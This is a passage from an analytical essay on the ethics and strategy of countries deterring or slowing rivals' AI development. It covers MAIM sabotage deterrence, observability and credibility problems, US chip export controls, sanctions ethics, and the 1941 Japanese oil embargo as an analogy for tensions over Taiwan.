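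Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, but they answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable line. They add that a line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Their example shows only that a state can be vague about its response. Everybody would know if hackers shut down the American power grid, but a foreign government might not know whether a recursion had begun. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft, which are deterred from entering NATO airspace although NATO has not announced exactly when it would shoot one down. However, NATO can tell when one enters because it can see the aircraft on radar.

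Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains why AI projects are so much harder to see. Counting chips and data centres can miss gains from better algorithms, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed. Progress could come faster than spies can report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can also make matters worse, since a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up. Each side has reason to understate its progress, so some of what spies find will be planted.

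Suppose, again with invented figures, that analysts watch 1,000 foreign projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. If they recognise 90 per cent of the real bids and mistake 10 per cent of the harmless projects for bids, they will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A government that sabotaged a project at every alarm would be wrong more than five times in six, even with analysts this accurate. Arnold's example of a false alarm is a country that stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service.

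Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks, and he finds the argument about inspections circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be deterrence by punishment again.

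Hendrycks and Khoja say that, if all else fails, a country can use an early act of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This is dangerous because the target may not know which of its projects provoked the attack, or may mistake it for the start of a war.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that he and his RAND colleagues did not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the threatened country could itself deter the sabotage. The first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that trying to prevent American dominance was more dangerous than accepting it.

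Even if the rival believed the threat, it might not give up its project. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. If it finished first, it might also be able to use its superintelligence to stop the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if it only slowed a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods if the threat applied mainly to the riskiest ones. If it refused every request for talks and inspections, others would learn how hostile it was. In tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the two sides commonly sabotaged each other but kept developing AI, only more slowly. He had yet to see sabotage or even missile strikes stop the work, though he admits he had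 seen few exercises.

This reply weakens the moral case for the threat. Much of the appeal of deterrence is the hope that nobody will have to carry out the threat. If the expected result is years of sabotage and somewhat slower progress, a government has to justify attacks it expects to carry out and whose only benefit is a delay.

### Fear of being second

Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and might act on a mistake. Arnold thinks uncertainty about who is close to superintelligence could produce the mutual fear that Shue describes, in which each government attacks first because it expects the other to.

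One reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out that sabotaging a rival's project probably wouldn't stop the rival from sabotaging yours. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles the other side would use to retaliate, but wrecking a data centre leaves its hackers and bombers still able to attack. The pressure to attack first is therefore weaker than between two nuclear powers whose missiles are exposed.

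But a state under threat also has reason to finish its project before anyone can stop it. It might hide its work and skip safety tests to save time. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race could produce this behaviour without any threats, but their argument that MAIM reduces it depends on states agreeing on warnings and inspections. If states adopted only the threats, they would have more reason to hurry than before.

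### Punishing an attack or preventing a project

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and that they think MAIM lacks or may lack. These are a clear line, clear visibility, knowing who attacked, being able to retaliate after a first strike, confidence that the retaliation will succeed, weapons that are hard to lose control of, and an understanding on both sides of how the standoff works.

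Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this list irrelevant. MAIM does not require a state to survive an attack and hit back, because the state acts before the rival finishes its project. The saboteur also doesn't need to be identifiable, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back regardless of who is behind it. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

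MAIM differs from deterrence by retaliation in a way that counts against it morally. A country that threatens only to retaliate targets only those who attack it. Under MAIM, a country that has attacked nobody can still become a target because of what another government thinks its project will lead to. Threats made under MAIM therefore need the same justification as preventive force. The comparison with Iran isn't reassuring either, since years of sabotage and threats were followed by bombing in 2025 and war in 2026.

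Another drawback of anonymous sabotage is that a developer whose training runs keep failing doesn't know which government is responsible, so it can't ask what would end the sabotage.

### When a threat is closer to self-protection

Threats against AI projects can resemble either self-defence or an imposed risk. A householder who warns his neighbours that he will fight off anyone who breaks in is protecting himself. They can see where his door is, are free to give him the same warning, and are safe if they stay outside. But he would be imposing a risk on them if he threatened to burn down any house whose owner seemed to be growing too powerful.

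A clear line lets the rival know what to avoid. *Refining MAIM* recommends drawing it well before a recursion, for instance when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers enough of them in one place to train a leading model. Outsiders can monitor a chip factory more easily than a research programme, so there would be fewer false alarms. But an earlier line would also stop harmless work, and more patients would wait longer for treatments. A government that chooses an earlier line gives up more of the benefits of AI to reduce the risk of war, and it should say so.

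A government that sets a limit on other countries' AI projects must also observe it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy, which they call risky, in which the United States would fortify and hide its own projects, promise massive retaliation against any saboteur, and keep open the possibility of decisive victory. If the United States also threatened to sabotage Chinese projects, it would be claiming a protection it denied to China. Even if the same rule applied to both countries, it could be unequal in practice. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so China could check American compliance more easily than the United States could check China's.

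Finally, the rival must be able to comply safely. Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot. China would not have that assurance while the American project continued, so the United States would also have to limit its own work or reassure China in some other way. IAPS considers whether the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard, but doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself.

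The nurse's country has no AI project to shut down, so it cannot make itself safer by complying with a threat. Two great powers could agree on a clear limit that applies equally to both and still expose her to ten crises without asking her government. Her government would have good reason to demand a place in the talks and to ask both powers to rule out the measures most likely to start a war.

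## Sanctions and chip export controls

Instead of attacking a rival's data centres or threatening to, a government can try to keep chips from reaching them. Officials usually present this as the peaceful choice, and it is gentler than bombing. But "sanctions" covers several different acts, some of which coerce people who have no part in the dispute. A trade measure can also help to start a war.

### Declining to sell, forbidding sales and punishing sellers

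A government that declines to sell chips it owns withholds only its own property. This is the sanction closest to abstention, although the government may keep using the chips itself.

More often, a government forbids companies subject to its laws from selling. Owners who wanted to make those sales can at least sue that government or help vote it out.

A government can also penalise foreign companies for dealing with its target, which is called a secondary sanction. Suppose a Malaysian company rents computers to a Chinese customer, as Malaysian law allows, and the United States threatens to cut off the company's chip supply unless it drops the customer. That is coercion to end a deal between two foreign parties, and the Malaysian company has endangered nobody unless the customer's project is itself dangerous.

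### What the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, began its current controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China in October 2022. As of early December 2026, the United States bars sales to China of Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for the older H200 with case-by-case review in January. The exporter must certify that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received, and that no American order will be delayed. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Chinese-owned companies outside China still face the presumption of refusal.

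Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had since stopped selling them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese companies were therefore short of H200s at least partly because of their own government, and that part of the shortage should not be counted as harm done by American controls.

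The United States also claims jurisdiction over many products made abroad with American technology, software or tools, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule extended this claim to more chipmaking machines, including some that contain chips nobody could have produced without American technology. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly.

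The newest rule concerns computers that Chinese companies rent. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that these companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but appeared to be free to use them remotely, and that data centres multiplied in South-East Asia to serve them. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre, or already runs a data centre that uses them, has needed an American licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it or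 blacklist companies.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some of their owners have good reason to feel cheated. The Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023. A seller has a reasonable claim to enforce a condition attached before a sale, but announcing the condition after the buyer has built a data centre is much harder to defend.

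Congress may go further with the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 that would press allies to stop selling and servicing many of the older machines that Chinese chip factories use. The main target is ASML, a Dutch company that dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government calls the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable", and that allies would have 150 days to comply before Washington enforced the limits itself. A later account gives them eight months.

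| American measure | Who must obey | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending the newest chips to China | Companies exporting from the United States | Forbidding one's own firms to sell |
| Licences for foreign-made tools that depend on American technology | Foreign toolmakers | Between forbidding and penalising third parties |
| Limits on renting computers to Chinese companies | Data-centre owners anywhere | Mostly penalising third parties |
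| Possible import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion | Foreign governments | Penalising third parties |

Foreign chip toolmakers are a borderline case because the United States can argue that their machines still contain American technology. A Dutch toolmaker might answer that it paid for that technology years ago.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

China has far less computing power than the United States. In *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimates that China has Chinese-designed chips equal to about a million H100s and has access to nearly a million more in data centres abroad. The United States has more than 30 million. He warns that everyone's numbers are uncertain, and smuggled chips would add an unknown amount to China's total.

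That gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, since American companies have spent so heavily that they might have been well ahead anyway. Better evidence comes from Chinese chip factories, where production losses can be traced to the lack of a particular machine. Since 2019 the Dutch government has barred ASML from supplying China with its best machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, so Chinese manufacturers make AI chips with older ones. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that only about 40 per cent of these chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent, and quotes an analyst who says the manufacturers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

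Chinese executives also behave as if the controls hurt. When the rule on rented computers came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Tencent would like the rule withdrawn, so Lau had a reason to exaggerate, but the company would have little need to rent abroad if it could get equally good chips at home.

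But there is also evidence that Chinese developers keep finding ways around the controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest their developers used banned Blackwell chips to train them. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) says that the controls have left China short of computing power, but that Chinese developers copy abilities from American models by training on their answers (distillation). Their openly published models have become more capable.

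The controls also give China a reason to build its own machines. One broker estimates, according to Hindustan Times, that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Meanwhile, China imported about 90 advanced lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025. Nick Brown, a researcher interviewed by ChinaTalk, thinks that at this rate China could approach the United States in AI chip production within a decade. His figures support his case for banning those sales, but they also show that the existing controls have a large gap.

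The export controls have very probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but nobody has shown how much they have delayed Chinese AI. They have not delayed American AI, which matters to anyone who fears superintelligence regardless of who builds it.

### Siege and the lesser evil

In "A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy" (1999), the philosopher Joy Gordon compares broad economic sanctions with siege. An army that surrounds a town and cuts off its food harms the poor, the sick and the children first. Soldiers and rulers go hungry last, because they control what is left. Gordon argues that sanctions on a whole economy harm people in the same order, so they fall hardest on those just-war theory is most meant to protect. She also objects that such sanctions use ordinary people's suffering as a means of pressuring their government.

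Gordon's point about who goes short first applies well to chip controls, even though nobody starves for lack of an AI chip. A government with too few chips can give them to its army and its leading AI laboratory and make hospitals and universities wait. The controls might then delay research on lung disease before they slowed the AI project that other countries fear.

James Pattison, a political theorist, defends sanctions in "The Morality of Sanctions" (2015) and *The Alternatives to War* (2018). He accepts that they can harm innocent people, but argues that they may still be the lesser evil when the realistic alternatives are war or leaving a grave wrong unopposed. This is a strong argument for preferring chip controls to an air raid, but a weaker one for having the controls at all. Most of the just-war tests suggest that a raid would be wrong if the training run were a year from completion.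 If so, the controls have to be better than doing nothing and better than negotiating, not just better than a raid.

Cécile Fabre argues in *Economic Statecraft* (2018) that a state may use economic sanctions to protect basic human rights if the sanctions are necessary, proportionate and likely enough to work. She holds that a merchant has no right to a sale that would make him a contributor to serious abuses, so a state that blocks the sale takes nothing he was entitled to. The same reasoning can justify some secondary sanctions, because foreign merchants have no right to such sales either.

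The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2024 rule that advanced chips could help China build weapons and run mass surveillance that violates human rights. Fabre's argument could support a ban on sales to the agencies that do this, and perhaps penalties for foreign suppliers who knowingly help them. It gives much less support to a rule that applies to every company headquartered in China, including one that designs medicines. Officials can reply that a company may be forced to share its chips with the army, and that outsiders could not tell. That is a fair reason for broad rules, though it means accepting losses to people who have abused no one. The November rule already exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend things, so the government could also exempt medical research.

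The stated purpose of the controls has also shifted. The 2024 rule concentrates on weapons and surveillance, while the January 2026 rule cites preserving American technological superiority. The United States takes a 25 per cent tariff on the H200s it lets through. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump has suggested letting China buy Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer models will have overtaken them. Selling dated chips while withholding new ones is a reasonable policy for a government that wants to stay ahead, but it would make little sense if the aim were to stop anyone from building a system that might kill everyone. An official who defends the controls on that ground is therefore defending a different policy from the present one.

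### Deaths under broad sanctions

The best-known estimate of how many people sanctions kill comes from "Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality", a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Global Health* by the economists Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot. It compares death rates with and without sanctions, by age group, in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021.

Governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble, where more people would be dying anyway, so it is hard to tell how many deaths the sanctions cause. Rodríguez and his colleagues tried several ways to separate the effect of sanctions from that of the existing trouble. They gave more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled the sanctioned ones, tested whether sanctions helped predict later death rates, and tracked those rates before and after sanctions began. They also used instrumental variables,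 factors that should influence whether a country is sanctioned but affect deaths only through the sanctions.

They estimated that unilateral sanctions, those imposed without the United Nations, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000). Children under five accounted for about half of the deaths. The effect was clearest for economic sanctions and for American ones, and they found no statistical evidence of an effect for UN sanctions.

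If the figure is even roughly right, sanctions have been killing people on the scale of war. But it rests on observational data, so a hidden cause, such as a government's growing brutality, could cause both the sanctions and the deaths. The confidence interval doesn't allow for that. Many poor countries also lack full death records, so some of the death figures come from demographic models. Researchers have been badly misled about sanctions before. A 1999 survey seemed to show that child deaths in Iraq had more than doubled under sanctions, but Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 that the Iraqi government had rigged it.

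The *Lancet* estimate doesn't apply to chip controls. Broad sanctions can kill by shrinking a whole economy, so that families can't afford food and hospitals can't import antibiotics or spare parts for their water pumps. China can still buy all of these without Nvidia chips. An average over 152 countries is also a poor guide to one very large economy that makes most of what it needs.

Chip controls cause different harms, which are real but nothing like famine. Like a military strike, they can delay new treatments for patients. Tighter limits on chipmaking tools could affect more people. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and household electronics, and Hindustan Times warns that the MATCH Act would tighten the supply by preventing Chinese factories from expanding. A carmaker in Brazil would then pay more for chips because of a dispute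 over superintelligence.

### The oil embargo of 1941

In July 1941 Japan, which had been fighting a war of conquest in China for four years, sent troops into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. The freeze left it unable to pay for that oil, and its stocks would last perhaps two years, or less if it fought. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to conquer South-East Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

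Two days before the freeze, Roosevelt told visitors that if he had cut off the oil earlier, Japan would probably have gone after the Dutch East Indies a year before, and there would have been a war.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off Japan's oil completely. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975, and Jonathan Utley soon afterwards, that he had intended to keep some oil flowing. In their account, officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused to release the frozen funds Japan needed to pay for it, and the freeze became a total embargo that nobody had formally ordered. Waldo Heinrichs's *Threshold of War* (1988) gives Roosevelt a larger part, arguing that he had reason to want a hard line because it might keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) treats the freeze as a deliberate attempt to cut Japan off financially.

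Historians also disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the war. Paul Schroeder argued in 1958 that the United States made war hard to avoid by insisting that Japan leave China, when it might have settled for stopping the advance to the south. Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) mainly blames Japan's leaders, who chose a war they did not expect to win because none of them would take responsibility for backing down. The timing supports part of each account. Japan's leaders agreed on 2 July, before the freeze, to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. But the embargo gave them a deadline, since every month of talks used up oil that the navy would need.

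None of this makes the embargo unjust. American fuel had been helping Japan bomb Chinese cities, and on Fabre's account the United States had every right to stop supplying it. Japan's government bears the chief responsibility for the attack it ordered. But a just sanction can still make war more likely, and starting with a financial measure did not protect the people who died in Manila and Singapore. A government that calls its sanctions peaceful because no one fires a shot leaves out how the other side may respond.

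### Chips and Taiwan

Chips in Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, can be compared to oil in the Dutch East Indies. China claims Taiwan as its territory. The argument is that if the United States keeps the best chips from China, China might try to take the factories.

China probably couldn't run Taiwan's chip factories if it seized them. Japan's engineers could repair a damaged oil well, but a leading chip factory depends on foreign machines, software and technicians. IO+ reports that the output of Chinese factories would start to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines, and an occupied factory in Taiwan would have the same problem with more advanced equipment. Losing access to new chips is also less urgent than losing access to oil, because existing chips keep working for years. If China were as desperate for chips as Japan was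 for oil in 1941, it would not leave 600,000 H200s in a warehouse in Hong Kong.

A more worrying possibility is that China destroys or blockades Taiwan's chip factories without hoping to use them. As long as Chinese companies depend on advanced chips from Taiwan, such an attack would also hurt China. Export controls reduce that loss and leave the United States with much more to lose, which could make an attack look more attractive to a Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence. But China would lose far more than chips in a war over Taiwan, and its claim to the island is much older than the AI industry. The controls are unlikely to cause an invasion by themselves, though they might influence a decision that was already close.

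So far China has answered with trade measures and warnings. Its foreign ministry called the November rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to a CNN report in HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The report adds that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States remain about 75 per cent below their level before China restricted them. Industry needs these metals for magnets and electronics. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures that week, shortly before its suspension of a ban on exporting other critical minerals was due to expire. Each side needs the other's exports, which may make both careful or may lead them to gradually cut each other off.

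The history of 1941 suggests two precautions. The first is to watch how officials apply a rule, since Roosevelt may have got a harsher embargo than he ordered. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, and WilmerHale reads this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The second is to avoid deadlines. Brown thinks a slow restriction on lithography machines would be less likely to provoke retaliation than a sudden one, because when a factory falls behind gradually, there is no date by which anyone has to act.

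Saying what would end the controls would also help. Japan knew that the United States wanted it to leave China and Indochina. The United States has not told China what it could do to get Blackwell chips, other than wait until they are out of date, so the controls give Beijing little to negotiate over. An offer to relax them in return for inspected limits on both countries' largest training runs would change that, and would be far more consistent with a fear of superintelligence than the present policy is.

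The danger of the controls depends mostly on what Chinese leaders think they are losing. If they see AI as an ordinary industry, a chip shortage is a costly nuisance. American officials who believe that superintelligence would settle the contest between the two countries should expect Chinese leaders who share that belief to see the loss of chips much as Japan's leaders saw the loss of oil in 1941.
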